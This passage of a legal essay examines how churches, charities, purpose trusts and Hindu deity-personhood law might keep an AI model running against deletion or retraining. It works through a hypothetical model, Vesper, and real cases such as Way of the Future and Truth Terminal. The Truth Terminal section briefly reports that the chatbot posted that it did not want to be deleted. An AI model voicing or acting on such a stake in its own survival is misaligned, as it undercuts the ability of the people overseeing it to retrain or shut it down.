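The argument could be more useful against the government. If a state prohibited churches from letting an AI system lead worship, it would come close to choosing their clergy, and the Fellowship would probably win, even if the law also covered schools and hospitals. Roberts explained that *Employment Division v. Smith*, the peyote case, concerned "outward physical acts", whereas choosing a minister is an internal decision that affects the church's mission.

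An order to delete every copy of a dangerous model is harder to classify. The Fellowship would say that the state was removing its minister. The state would answer that it was destroying a hazard, wherever anyone kept it, and did not care who led the services. I think the state's answer is better. A bishop's right to choose clergy does not stop police from arresting a priest for fraud, even though the arrest leaves the parish without its priest.

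Northgate would also have its ordinary legal claims. In *Hosanna-Tabor*, the Supreme Court limited its decision to employment discrimination suits and expressed no view on employees' claims for breach of contract or torts. A software company's suit over a licence has even less to do with choosing a minister than those claims do.

### Property, fraud and private benefit

Churches are subject to ordinary property law. In *Jones v. Wolf* (1979), a congregation in Macon, Georgia, voted 164 to 94 to leave its Presbyterian denomination, and both sides claimed the building. The Supreme Court held that a state court could settle the dispute with "neutral principles of law", as long as it didn't decide a religious question. The state court could read the deeds, the corporate charter and the church's constitution as it would any other documents.

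The Fellowship could split in a similar way over retraining, with one faction wanting to update Vesper and the other believing that the update would destroy it. A judge couldn't decide which version was the true Vesper, but could decide which faction controlled the corporation that owned the weights. The Court pointed out in *Jones* that churches can settle such matters in advance by writing the answer into their deeds or charter. A judge would take the same approach if Northgate claimed that the church's copy was stolen or that its licence had expired, and would apply the licence's terms regardless of the members' reverence for Vesper.

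Religious status doesn't excuse fraud either. As in *Ballard*, a jury could decide whether the leaders believed what they told donors. Many accusations wouldn't involve their religious beliefs. For example, a prosecutor could prove the leaders lied if they collected money to store Vesper's weights but had no copy.

A charity also has to serve the public, and its earnings may not enrich insiders. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the IRS's decision to revoke the tax exemption of the Church of Scientology of California, partly because money had flowed to its founder, L. Ron Hubbard, and his family. Spending money on Vesper would probably not break this rule about insiders, since a model is not a person with a private interest. But the Fellowship could lose its exemption if it overpaid insiders, for example by renting computers at too high a price from a company its president owned.

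### Why the directors have to be human

A group that reveres an AI system might want to put it in charge, but corporate law generally prevents this. Delaware requires each director of a corporation to be a natural person, and California's nonprofit law defines directors as natural persons. Hoel and Aguirre include "natural-person control" among their recommendations for AI policy.

The United Foundation of AI Rights (UFAIR), a small campaign group, has tested the idea in practice but not in court. Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, founded it with a chatbot called Maya. He told the Guardian in 2025 that three humans and seven AIs led it. The humans can let the AIs draft statements and follow their advice, but under rules like those in Delaware and California, only the humans could be directors, with the votes and duties of that role.

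A church that says its faith requires an AI leader might find partial support in Justice Thomas's separate opinion in *Catholic Charities*. He argued that church autonomy lets a religious body define its own structure, and that the corporations it forms to manage its worldly affairs don't define it. On that view, the Fellowship could regard Vesper as its spiritual head while a corporation with human directors owned the servers. But this is only one justice's view, since the majority didn't reach the church-autonomy argument. The directors would also keep legal control of the off switch.

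### Is an AI system's welfare a charitable purpose?

The Keeling Foundation, which holds a copy of Vesper's weights but doesn't worship Vesper, would need a charitable purpose other than religion. A charity could probably preserve an influential AI model for the public to study, as a museum may preserve an old calculating machine. Research into whether AI systems can suffer would also count as a scientific or educational purpose if the charity shared its results.

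It's less certain that a charity could care for Vesper purely for Vesper's sake. Section 501(c)(3) covers "the prevention of cruelty to children or animals" but doesn't mention machines. Older English cases about animals show how a court might approach the question. In *Re Wedgwood* (1915), the Court of Appeal upheld a gift for the protection of animals, partly because the judges thought kindness to animals improves human morals. In *Re Grove-Grady* (1929), the same court refused to treat a wildlife refuge as charitable, because its purpose was to keep people away from the animals and the judges saw no benefit to humans. An English statute now lists animal welfare as a charitable purpose.

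Following the reasoning in *Wedgwood*, a charity for AI welfare could argue that people who abuse a humanlike chatbot become crueller to other people. Evidence could support or undermine this claim. The argument would be stronger for a running system that people talk to than for weights in a vault, which are more like the animals in the refuge. An American court might accept a broader argument about moral concern for beings that may be conscious, but advocates would probably still have to explain how the public benefits.

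Campaigning for AI rights can also affect a group's tax status. A 501(c)(3) charity may do only a limited amount of lobbying, and it can't campaign for new legislation if its main goal can be achieved only that way. A group whose central aim is a statute giving AI systems rights would probably have to use a different tax category, in which donors usually can't deduct their gifts. Some groups mix advocacy with other work. The Covenant's *Treasury Status*, a page soliciting cryptocurrency, lists grants for "emerging AI consciousnesses", education and a legal defence fund for "consciousness rights". Anyone can see the payments on a public blockchain, but that doesn't give donors the right to challenge them.

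### Who can take a charity to court

Suppose the Keeling Foundation's directors lose interest in Vesper and decide to erase it. Vesper can't sue them, just as the horses in a sanctuary can't sue its trustees. Members of the public usually can't either. Because a charity's purpose is to benefit the public, American law relies mainly on the state attorney general to enforce that purpose on the public's behalf. This role gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California a say in OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

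An attorney general can sometimes stop a charity from abandoning its main activity. In the 1970s, a California nonprofit called Queen of Angels leased the hospital it ran in Los Angeles to a private operator and planned to spend the rent on clinics for the poor. The attorney general objected. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a state appeals court held that the nonprofit's founding documents committed it to running a hospital, so it couldn't stop doing so and spend its assets on clinics, however worthy.

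This may be the best precedent for someone who wants a charity to keep a model running. If the Keeling Foundation's purpose under its articles were to operate Vesper, and donors had given money on that basis, an attorney general could argue that the directors had no right to switch it off and fund AI research instead. The wording would matter a great deal, because a purpose of "preserving" Vesper might allow the directors to store the file offline, and a purpose of "advancing public understanding of AI" might allow them to delete it.

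But the attorney general has to want to sue. State charity offices have limited staff and many abuses to pursue that are more obvious, and an attorney general who thought Vesper was dangerous might welcome its deletion. Other people have narrower rights to sue. A director who disagrees with the rest of the board often can. A donor usually can't unless the terms of the gift reserved a right to enforce it, as the Connecticut Supreme Court held in *Carl J. Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997). California's attorney general can also authorise a private person to sue over a charity's assets. Joan Pratt, the retired teacher who wanted to be Vesper's guardian, could ask for that permission without proving that Vesper had any interests, but a refusal would probably end the matter.

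States supervise churches less than secular charities. California sharply limited its attorney general's power over religious corporations in 1980, after the state had put the Worldwide Church of God into receivership. The attorney general can still act on crimes and on some money that a church raises from the public for a stated purpose. A Californian church that owned Vesper would therefore face less state interference than a secular charity, but the state would also be less able to protect Vesper from the church.

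### Way of the Future

Anthony Levandowski, who had worked on self-driving cars at Google, set up his AI church in 2015. It became public in 2017, when Wired reported on its founding papers. They committed the church to "the realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence", as quoted in Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021). Levandowski was the church's "Dean" and the chief executive of its nonprofit corporation. The IRS recognised the organisation as tax-exempt in 2017.

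The church had no particular model to protect, because its godhead didn't exist yet. It planned to support research that would help create it, and the church's papers left Levandowski in charge. Its annual IRS returns showed the same balance of $175,172 as far back as 2017, according to a TechCrunch report quoted on Slashdot. The unchanged balance suggests that the church wasn't doing much.

Levandowski began to dissolve Way of the Future in June 2020 and finished at the end of that year. The whole $175,172 went to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil-rights charity. This followed the normal rule that a 501(c)(3) organisation's remaining assets must go to charitable or public purposes when it closes. The rule stops founders from keeping the money, but it would give an AI system very little security. If Way of the Future had owned a model, the weights could have gone to another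 charity with no interest in running them.

In November 2023 Levandowski told Bloomberg that he was bringing back Way of the Future and that a couple of thousand people were involved. In 2025 Bojanovska Popovska still wrote of its "potential revival". The church is good evidence that an American can register an AI religion and get a tax exemption for it, but nobody asked a court to decide what the church could protect.

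### Truth Terminal and the Truth Collective

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that its supporters describe as having its own money. Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, built it in 2024 by further training Meta's open model Llama on his conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus. He gave it an account on X, where it posted crude jokes and posted that it didn't want to be deleted. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin that July. In October an anonymous user created a cryptocurrency token called GOAT, based on one of the bot's running jokes. Truth Terminal endorsed the token, its total value passed $1 billion, and speculators sent the bot large amounts of GOAT and other tokens, hoping for publicity.

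Ayrey looked after the bot's wallet because a chatbot can't own one. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reports that he promised at the time to move it to "a legal entity (trust or similar)" designed for the bot's needs, and to leave its token holdings alone until he had a transparent way of governing them. The nonprofit Truth Collective followed in early 2025. It is meant to hold the bot's crypto assets and intellectual property until AI systems can own property and pay taxes, according to dev.ua's *An AI bot from New Zealand became a crypto millionaire*, which summarises a BBC report from October 2025. The crypto assets were worth more than $66 million at their peak in early 2025. In a post summarised in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*, Ayrey described Truth Collective as a short-term solution that would protect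 the bot from outside interference until it could become autonomous. No country has since let an AI system own property, so the arrangement has no clear end date.

According to a profile in Pirate Wires, the foundation lets Truth Terminal "enter into legal contracts with the help of human custodians". The bot isn't a legal person, so the party to such a contract would be the foundation or a custodian. If a supplier broke the contract, the humans would decide whether to sue.

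Ayrey also has a lot of control over what the bot appears to want. He has said that Truth Terminal writes all its own posts, but it can't publish them without him. He told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that he selects among branches of its output. A custodian who tried to follow the bot's wishes would be following ones Ayrey had helped to choose. In the same interview, Ayrey warned against treating such systems as if they had a soul and called them "really good simulations of people".

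It's less clear who controls the money. All Global News' *Truth Terminal*, an unsigned article, says that withdrawals need the approval of both Ayrey and a "Truth Terminal council". If that's right, Ayrey can't spend the money alone, but he can block others from spending it. The arrangement would still be among humans, and any claim the bot had on them would depend on the foundation's rules and on someone able to enforce them.

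Truth Terminal has repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money, according to Pirate Wires. If the Truth Collective were an American charity, its directors would have to protect the fund by overruling the AI system they held it for, because a charity can't give its assets to an insider.

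## Trusts set up to keep an AI system running

Before he set up the Truth Collective, Andy Ayrey promised to move Truth Terminal's money into a trust or something similar. Unlike a charity, a trust can serve a purpose that doesn't benefit the public. Its trustee must also follow terms that someone else wrote. A supporter of an AI system could therefore try to use a trust to make other people keep the system running, even after the supporter's death.

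### How a trust works

A trust usually begins when one person, the settlor, gives property to another, the trustee, to hold for the benefit of a third, the beneficiary. Suppose a woman gives her brother $50,000 in trust for her granddaughter's education. The brother becomes the legal owner of the money, so he can open the bank account and pay the university, but he can't spend it on himself. If he does, the granddaughter can sue him, and a court can make him repay it. The settlor usually sets out the terms in a document, which lawyers often call a deed.

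Most American states have adopted a version of the *Uniform Trust Code* (2000), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Under the Code, no trust exists until the trustee receives some property, though the property needn't be worth much. Property means anything a person can own, including a legal claim against someone else.

The granddaughter's right to sue matters because courts traditionally refused to recognise a private trust that nobody could enforce. In *Morice v. Bishop of Durham* (1804), Ann Cracherode left the rest of her estate to the bishop to spend on "objects of benevolence and liberality" of his choosing. The bishop didn't claim the money for himself, but the judge, Sir William Grant, held that the trust failed because benevolence was wider than charity and no particular person could ask a court to enforce the gift. He said, "There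 must be somebody in whose favour the court can decree performance." The money went to Cracherode's relatives.

Lawyers call this the beneficiary rule. Crawford (2026) argues in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* that the rule's real function was to ensure that someone with a legal claim could monitor the trustee. If that is right, a legislature can allow trusts without beneficiaries as long as it provides for someone else to monitor the trustee.

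The trustee would have to be a human or a company. In *AI and trusteeship*, Brown rejects AI trustees because of the duties that come with the role, and would limit AI systems to operational work.

### Trusts that need no beneficiary

Charitable trusts are the oldest exception to the beneficiary rule. They can last forever, and the attorney general can enforce them. The Uniform Trust Code also lets the settlor sue, whereas the Connecticut court in *Herzog* did not let the donor do so.

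Pets are a more recent exception. The law treats them as property, so they can't inherit. The tobacco heiress Doris Duke, who died in 1993, left $100,000 for the care of her pets in an honorary trust. Courts considered such trusts unenforceable, according to the ABA Journal, so the animals' care depended entirely on the trustee. Section 408 of the Code makes pet trusts enforceable. The settlor can name an enforcer, who can take the trustee to court, and a judge can appoint one if the settlor didn't.

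Section 409 does the same for other private purposes, such as looking after a grave. Delaware goes further in section 3556 of title 12 of its code, which *House Bill No. 103* revised in August 2025. The Cayman Islands have offered their own version since 1997, called the STAR trust after the Special Trusts (Alternative Regime) Law. A STAR trust can benefit people, purposes or both, but even its human beneficiaries can't enforce it unless they are also enforcers.

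| Type of trust | Time limit | Who can enforce it | Can a court cut back excess money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable trust | None | The attorney general, the settlor under the Uniform Trust Code, and people with a special interest | Yes, by redirecting it to similar charitable purposes |
| Pet trust (section 408) | The life of the last animal it covers | An enforcer whom the settlor or a court appoints | Yes; it usually goes back to the settlor or the settlor's successors |
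| Purpose trust (section 409) | 21 years, unless a state chooses another period | The same as for a pet trust | The same as for a pet trust |
| Delaware purpose trust (section 3556) | The section sets none | An enforcer; the deed can give one person the exclusive right to sue | The section gives no such power |
| Cayman STAR trust | None | The enforcer | No specific power, though a court can reform a trust that has become impracticable or obsolete |

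Courts do use their power to reduce overfunded trusts. In 2008 a New York judge applied the state's own pet-trust law and cut a $12 million trust for hotel owner Leona Helmsley's dog to $2 million.

### Could an AI system be the beneficiary?

Michael Moosbrugger proposes an "AI Development Trust" that would let AI systems hold beneficial economic interests under existing trust law. Moosbrugger's companion paper includes a template for the trust and sets out four levels of rights for AI systems that show a persistent identity, continuous memory, economic participation and accountable behaviour.

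Trusts are appealing because a trustee can already hold property for someone who can't manage it, such as a baby. If a trustee could hold the weights of the AI system Vesper and a computing budget for it in the same way, the trustee would owe duties to Vesper, and deleting it would be a serious breach.

The comparison fails because a baby can own property, even though she needs an adult to manage it. The Uniform Trust Code defines a beneficiary as a "person", which includes individuals, corporations and "any other legal or commercial entity". Those last words don't cover an AI system because, according to the official comment, a beneficiary must have the capacity to hold legal title to the property, which no AI system has. Assessing Vesper's memory and behaviour wouldn't change this, because a private organisation can't make an AI system a legal person, whatever level of rights it chooses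 to award.

If a deed named Vesper as the beneficiary anyway, a sympathetic judge might treat the arrangement as a purpose trust for Vesper's upkeep. A stricter judge would hold that the trust had failed, and the trustee would have to return the property to the settlor or the settlor's heirs.

A statute could remove this obstacle. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI proposes giving very capable AI systems the legal right to own property, make contracts and bring certain claims for harm, to reduce the danger they pose. An AI system with the right to own property could probably also be a trust beneficiary.

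That would create a new difficulty, because section 411 of the Code lets the settlor and all the beneficiaries together end a private trust even if it still has an important purpose to serve. A developer that had set up a trust for its own model, and could still retrain the model, might train it to consent. The Code lets a representative consent for a beneficiary who is unable to, but not if the representative has a conflict of interest. A statute on AI beneficiaries would need a similar safeguard against the developer.

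Settlors can also get around the problem by naming a human beneficiary. Rounds's *Trusts for pets* describes a trust that pays someone a yearly sum on condition that she takes in a pet and cares for it properly. A settlor could pay Joan Pratt, the retired teacher, for as long as she kept Vesper running. Pratt could enforce her own payments, so the trust would satisfy the beneficiary rule without a special statute. But she could also give up the income and switch Vesper off.

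*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* relies partly on people's honesty instead. The developer would make ordinary, enforceable contracts with people the AI systems had suggested, and those people would make promises to the AI systems. They might well keep their word, but no court would enforce their promises, so the AI systems would be in much the same position as Duke's pets.

### Making the model's survival the purpose

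Someone can avoid the question of whether Vesper is a person by setting up a purpose trust to keep it running. Crawford thinks the law "most likely" already allows trusts that maintain AI companions in perpetuity. No court seems to have ruled on such a trust, but she is probably right, at least about Delaware.

Section 3556 allows a trust for any declared purpose that is "not impossible of attainment". According to Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025), people commonly use such trusts to maintain collections of cars or manuscripts, to control a business, and to look after a cryogenically preserved person or animal. The cryopreservation trusts are the closest to Vesper. If a trustee may spend money for decades to keep a body frozen in the hope of reviving it, a trustee could presumably also pay for the electricity to run a chatbot that people already use.

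The main legal risk is that a judge might call the purpose capricious. Under the comment to section 404 of the Uniform Trust Code, frivolous or capricious purposes are contrary to public policy. In *Brown v. Burdett* (1882), an English court refused to enforce a will that required trustees to block up most of a house for 20 years. A trust that kept Vesper's weights in a vault and forbade anyone to use them would be open to the same objection, though the trustees could answer that archives also lock things away. The purpose would be easier to defend if the trust offered Vesper to the public or to researchers.

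Outside Delaware, the time limit may be a bigger problem. Vermont's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* statute prevents anyone from enforcing a purpose trust for more than 21 years. Under Illinois's version, a trust that still exists after that time must also end, and the trustee must distribute what is left. In Vesper's case, that would include the weights. Unless the deed said who should receive them, they might pass to the founder's heirs, who could delete them.

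The 21-year limit is long compared with the life of an AI model, and legislatures can change it. Delaware's section has no limit. The Oregon State Bar (2025) describes how section 409 caused problems for people who wanted to use purpose trusts to own businesses, and Oregon passed a separate law for these "stewardship trusts" in 2019. The AI developer Anthropic also uses a trust in its corporate governance, but that trust's function isn't to preserve a model (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). A state that wanted to encourage trusts for AI systems could pass a law like Oregon's or add AI systems to its pet-trust statute. If it used the pet-trust statute, it would have to replace the rule that the trust ends when the animal dies, because people can keep copying a file indefinitely.

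The enforcer is probably the most useful feature of a purpose trust for Vesper's supporters. Pratt could become the enforcer if the founder named her in the deed or a court appointed her. She wouldn't have to prove that Vesper had interests of its own, as she would to become its guardian. If the trustee shut Vesper down to save money, she could sue him for breaking the terms of the trust. But she would be enforcing the founder's instructions, not speaking for Vesper as the manager of a Hindu deity's property can for the deity.

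Delaware law normally requires an enforcer to act in good faith for the trust's purpose, but the deed can remove that duty. The deed can also give the enforcer the exclusive right to sue, so that nobody else could act if she lost interest. If it does not, anyone whose interest in the purpose goes beyond the general public's can ask the Court of Chancery to replace her. The Fellowship's members, who consult Vesper every day, might qualify.

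The plan assumes that the settlor has the right to give the model to the trust, and this assumption is the part most likely to fail. Trust statutes can create enforcers and remove time limits, but they don't transfer a developer's property to people who want to keep its model running. A legislature could order a developer to hand over a copy, but if the weights are the developer's property, the US Constitution would probably require the government to compensate the developer.

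### What did the foundation receive?

The Keeling Foundation's case depends on whether Northgate's late founder signed the deed for himself or for the company. A founder doesn't own his company's assets, even if he owns all its shares. If he signed for himself, he was trying to give away something that belonged to Northgate, and the foundation acquired at most whatever was his, such as the drive that held the file. If he signed for Northgate with the board's approval, Northgate was the settlor. Under the Code, a settlor can revoke a trust unless its terms expressly say otherwise. If the deed made the trust irrevocable, Northgate's new managers couldn't take the gift back merely because they regretted it.

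Even if the board did approve, the foundation still has to show which rights Northgate gave it, because "owning" model weights can mean several things. A company can own the drive that stores the file. It may own a copyright in the file, although it is unsettled whether copyright covers numbers that an automated process produced. It may also have a trade secret if it takes reasonable steps to keep the file confidential. If Northgate transferred all these rights, the foundation could run Vesper, let others run it and perhaps sue anyone who copied it without permission.

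Northgate might instead have granted a licence, which is permission to use the weights within limits. A trustee can hold a licence as trust property, but putting it in trust doesn't change those limits. If the licence covered five years of research, the foundation couldn't use it to offer a public chatbot in the sixth year, even if the deed required the foundation to keep Vesper available forever.

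The foundation would be in the weakest position if it had received only a copy of the weights. Under US copyright law, owning a copy of a work doesn't include owning its copyright. Someone who buys a novel can still read it, but running a model requires loading its weights into a computer's memory, which may count as making another copy. The Copyright Act has an exception for owners of a copy of a computer program, but to use it the foundation would have to show that a file of weights is a program and that it owned its copy.

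Northgate could also sue over its trade secret if the foundation knew, or should have known, that the founder had no right to hand over the file. Under federal law, Northgate would have three years to sue from when it discovered the misuse or should have. If Northgate had known about the foundation's copy for a decade and done nothing, the delay might defeat its trade-secret claim.

These problems are much smaller for a model whose developer has published the weights under a permissive licence. A supporter can download a copy, put it in trust and leave money to run it. But such a model is already hard to erase, because many people have copies. A trust is therefore easiest to set up for the models that need the least protection from deletion. The trust can still help by paying for computers and obliging someone to run the model on them.

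Northgate could give Vesper much stronger protection if it acted while it still wanted the model to survive. It could transfer the weights and the associated rights to a trust and receive a licence to sell the service in return. Northgate's later managers could end the service but couldn't order the trustee to delete the weights. Creditors might be able to undo the transfer if Northgate was insolvent at the time or meant to cheat them.

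### What the deed can require and what it costs

If the foundation owns its copy of Vesper outright, the deed can set detailed rules for what the foundation does with it. The deed could require the foundation to keep at least one instance running, give the public a certain number of hours of access each week, move the weights to new hardware when the old machines wear out, and never retrain the model. It could also name replacement trustees and enforcers. But it couldn't require Northgate to provide engineers, safety updates or server space unless Northgate had separately agreed to.

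As with a charity's articles, a deed that asked only for Vesper's "preservation" might let the foundation just keep the file in storage, which would cost very little. Running the model for the public could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

Suppose the founder also left $3 million, which earns 3% a year after inflation. The foundation could spend $90,000 a year indefinitely without reducing the fund. If Vesper cost $200,000 a year to run, the money would last about 20 years, and at $400,000 it would last less than nine. Computing may become cheaper, and if the cost started at $400,000 and fell by a tenth every year, the fund would last about 27 years. But an old model may need software and chips that nobody else still uses, and the foundation would then have to pay for their upkeep alone.

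A trust can end before its money runs out. Under section 414 of the Code, a trustee can end a trust worth less than $50,000 if its value no longer justifies the cost of administering it. States can choose a different figure, and the settlor can restrict the trustee's power in the deed. A court can end an uneconomic trust of any size, and the settlor can't take that power away.

A fund that is too large could also cause a dispute. Under section 409, a court can decide that the trust has more money than its purpose requires. The excess goes to the founder's successors unless the deed provides otherwise, so his heirs would have reason to argue that Vesper needed only one instance. The foundation might answer that the founder wanted a service for thousands of people. A judge would look for the answer in the deed, but would have more difficulty than the judge in the Helmsley case, because a dog's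 needs are limited while a model can use almost any amount of computing.

Section 3556 gives Delaware's courts no similar power, so a very rich settlor could commit a fortune to running a chatbot. Crawford worries about the distributional effects of such trusts and about how much discretion they give trustees. She proposes time limits on the trusts, caps on the resources people can commit to them, stricter duties and more oversight. Those reforms would make purpose trusts less useful to someone who wants to protect an AI system permanently.

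### When the purpose becomes unlawful or out of date

A trust can't authorise a trustee to break the law. Under the comment to section 404, a trust's purpose is illegal if carrying it out would involve a crime or a tort (a wrong for which the victim can sue). This makes the ownership dispute even more important, because if running Vesper would misuse Northgate's trade secret, the foundation would lose its right to the file and the trust's purpose would also be unlawful.

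A lawful purpose can also become unlawful later. If Congress banned models with Vesper's capabilities, the foundation would have to obey, and Pratt couldn't get a court order forcing it to keep the model running. Under section 410 of the Code, a trust ends to the extent that its purpose has become unlawful, contrary to public policy or impossible. If the ban allowed researchers to keep such models offline, the trust might survive for that purpose.

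Section 412 also lets courts modify a trust's terms, or end the trust, when circumstances the settlor didn't anticipate make this a better way to further the trust's purposes. Courts should follow the settlor's probable intention as far as they can. If the deed required the foundation to run Vesper on a chip that nobody made any longer, a judge would probably allow a different one. A request to retrain Vesper would be harder to decide. The foundation might argue that retraining was the only way to keep the model secure, while Pratt might argue that it would replace what the founder wanted to preserve. The founder could have prevented much of this dispute by stating which changes he would accept.

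In Delaware, the people involved can sometimes change a purpose trust by agreement, without going to court. Any serving enforcer must normally consent or at least not object. Because the trust has no beneficiary who must approve the change, a small group could agree to reduce Vesper's protection. A founder who wanted to prevent this would have to choose an enforcer likely to refuse.

Under the Delaware Code's *Trusts* chapter, if a trust can no longer serve its purpose, the Court of Chancery must put the property to a use consistent with the settlor's purposes, unless the deed provides otherwise. The property doesn't automatically go back to the settlor's family. If the government ordered the foundation to delete Vesper, for example, the court could let the foundation spend the remaining money on preserving records of Vesper's conversations or on running a different model.

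## Hindu deities as legal persons

Indian law treats Hindu deities as legal persons, whereas a purpose trust can only oblige people to look after a thing. A deity can own land, sue a trespasser and owe income tax, although humans must act in its name. This is the closest precedent for people who revere an AI system, because Indian courts developed it for something that people worship and that has no human members.

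### How a deity owns property

A Hindu temple usually has a main image, often of stone or bronze. Priests consecrate it in a ceremony that worshippers believe brings the deity into the image. The priests then treat the deity like the master of a house, serving meals, changing the deity's clothes and putting the deity to bed at night. Donors give land and money to the deity by name.

A deity can't sign a lease, so a human manager called a shebait signs for it. The founder of the worship is normally the first shebait, and the office passes to the founder's heirs unless the founder arranged otherwise. The shebait possesses and manages the deity's property but doesn't own it. *Understanding The Misunderstood* (Shrivastava and Tiwari, 2021) traces the limits of the job through nineteenth-century cases. In 1869 the Privy Council, the court in London that heard final appeals from British India,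 held that a shebait couldn't transfer ownership of a deity's land. A few years later it let shebaits borrow for repairs, worship and lawsuits, as long as the debt was proportionate to the need, and such debts also bind later shebaits.

In 1861 the attendants of a temple at Dakor, in western India, asked the government to exempt the temple's offerings from income tax because they belonged to the idol. But the attendants later claimed the offerings as their own. The Bombay High Court ruled against them in the 1880s and ordered the recovery of whatever they had misappropriated.

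If the shebait neglects the deity or has a conflict of interest, someone else can sue as the deity's next friend, meaning a person who conducts a lawsuit for a party who can't, such as a child.

### The Mullick family's idol

The leading case began as a dispute between brothers. Mutty Lal Mullick, a wealthy man in Calcutta who died in 1846, had consecrated an idol in his house. By the twentieth century, his three grandsons were taking year-long turns conducting the worship. The second, Pramatha, moved the idol to his own house for his turn, and in 1917 his brother Pradyumna objected. Pradyumna relied on an 1888 deed in which their father had dedicated a building to the idol and required the idol to stay there unless the family provided another building of at least the same value.

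In *Pramatha Nath Mullick v. Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (1925), a lawyer argued that a Hindu idol had been the property of the litigants' father, and agreed when pressed that the father could have thrown it into the river. The Privy Council rejected that argument. Lord Shaw described a Hindu idol as a "juristic entity" that can sue and be sued, and compared the shebait's powers to those of someone managing an infant heir's estate. The father had given the idol a building but had not given away the idol itself, so "the will of the idol in regard to location must be respected".

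The shebait normally expresses that will. Here the brothers shared the office and disagreed, so the Privy Council wanted a disinterested, court-appointed next friend to represent the idol. In a later judgment on Indian Kanoon, a judge attributed this to the case's peculiar facts, so a deity doesn't automatically get its own representative whenever its managers disagree.

Lord Shaw also denied that a custodian has the power to destroy, degrade or injure a family idol. For supporters of an AI system, this is the most useful point in the case. An American church that owns a model can generally erase it, but the Mullicks couldn't lawfully have destroyed their idol, even though it had been passed down to them with the family house.

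### What exactly is the legal person?

The legal person could be the stone idol, the god or something else. Hindu philosophers disagreed about this long before the British arrived. The Caravan's *False Idols* (2018) describes the Purva Mimamsa school, whose members denied that gods have bodies or can own things. One of them, Medhatithi, argued in about the ninth century that an owner can do as he likes with his property, whereas gods neither use wealth nor protect it.

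Indian judges later drew on these sceptics. In 1909 the Calcutta High Court considered a will that left money to set up and worship an image of the goddess Kali. A gift normally needs an existing recipient, and the image didn't exist when the testator died. The court upheld the gift because the real recipient was the "pious purpose". In *Deoki Nandan v. Murlidhar* (1956), the Supreme Court of India added that a deity owns its property only in a figurative sense and that the worshippers are the true beneficiaries.

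The Supreme Court applied the same idea to tax in *Yogendra Nath Naskar v. Commissioner of Income-Tax* (1969), which held that a deity was an "individual" under the income-tax law and had to pay tax through its shebaits. According to *Recognising generative and autonomous AI as a 'juridical person'* (Ganguli, 2024), the Court reasoned that no god or supernatural being can be a person in law. A deity can be one only as the symbol of its donor's purpose. If the law lets that symbol own property and collect rent, it can also tax the rent.

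India's Supreme Court worked out the doctrine most fully in *M. Siddiq v. Mahant Suresh Das* (2019), a bitter dispute over a site in Ayodhya where many Hindus believe the god Ram was born. In December 1949 Hindu activists broke into a sixteenth-century mosque on the site and left idols inside. In 1989 a retired judge, Deoki Nandan Agarwal, sued for the site as next friend of two plaintiffs, the deity Ram and the birthplace itself. A mob demolished the mosque in 1992. In 2010 the Allahabad High Court divided the land between three parties. The Supreme Court unanimously awarded the disputed site to the Hindu side, to be held by a trust set up by the government, and ordered that Muslims receive land elsewhere.

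The Court accepted the deity as a legal person, although nobody had produced a deed dedicating property to it. The Court attached legal personality to the pious purpose of continuing the worship of Ram at Ayodhya rather than to the physical idol, so the legal person would survive even if someone moved or destroyed the idol.

The Court refused to make the land a legal person. If the land had been a person, nobody else could have owned it, and the Muslim parties would have lost their claim for that reason alone. The judges decided who owned the site mainly by weighing evidence of possession and worship. Legal personality allowed the deity to sue, but its side still had to prove a better claim to the land than its opponents had.

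The case also shows how much power the doctrine gives to whoever speaks for the deity. The Caravan reported in 2018 that every next friend of Ram after Agarwal had ties to one of two Hindu nationalist organisations. Singh (2025), in *Juristic Personhood and Property*, argues that making an idol a legal person amounts to giving rights to the community behind it. This seems right, and it matters more when two religious communities want the same land than when a family is deciding where to keep its own idol.

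### The god who wanted privacy

In 2018 the lawyer J. Sai Deepak asked India's Supreme Court to extend the rights of a Hindu deity, Ayyappan, beyond owning property to include constitutional rights. Ayyappan's temple at Sabarimala, in Kerala, did not admit women between the ages of 10 and 50, and worshippers there regard him as a perpetual bachelor. Deepak, who represented a group that supported the ban, argued that Ayyappan was a person and so had the constitutional right to follow his own religious path. He also argued that the god had a right to privacy, which would protect his celibacy.

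The Court struck down the ban by four votes to one. Justice Chandrachud was the only judge to answer Deepak's argument in a written opinion. He reasoned that being a juristic person for some purposes doesn't give a deity constitutional rights. He added that the right of religious groups to manage their own affairs belongs to groups of people, and that the women's rights would prevail over any claim the deity had. Because the other judges didn't discuss the point, his view isn't a holding of the Court.

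His answer fits what a deity can and can't do. A deity can receive a gift or suffer from neglect, which is enough for property law. But it can't act on its own, and people decide what its interests are, whereas constitutional rights are mainly for those who can act for themselves. Another reason is particular to India, whose constitution protects religious freedom but lets the state reform Hindu temples, for example by opening them to all castes. Treating deities as owners lets judges avoid telling worshippers what their gods are. A temple's managers also find it harder to block reform in a god's name when deities have no constitutional rights.

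Shrivastava and Tiwari think Chandrachud was wrong. The constitution guarantees freedom of religion to "all persons" and doesn't define the word. A general statute on interpretation provides that "person" shall include companies, associations and bodies of individuals, and they argue that "include" allows for others. The US Supreme Court relied on a similar definition in *Hobby Lobby*. But everything on the Indian list consists of human beings, and the definition doesn't specify what else a judge should count as a person.

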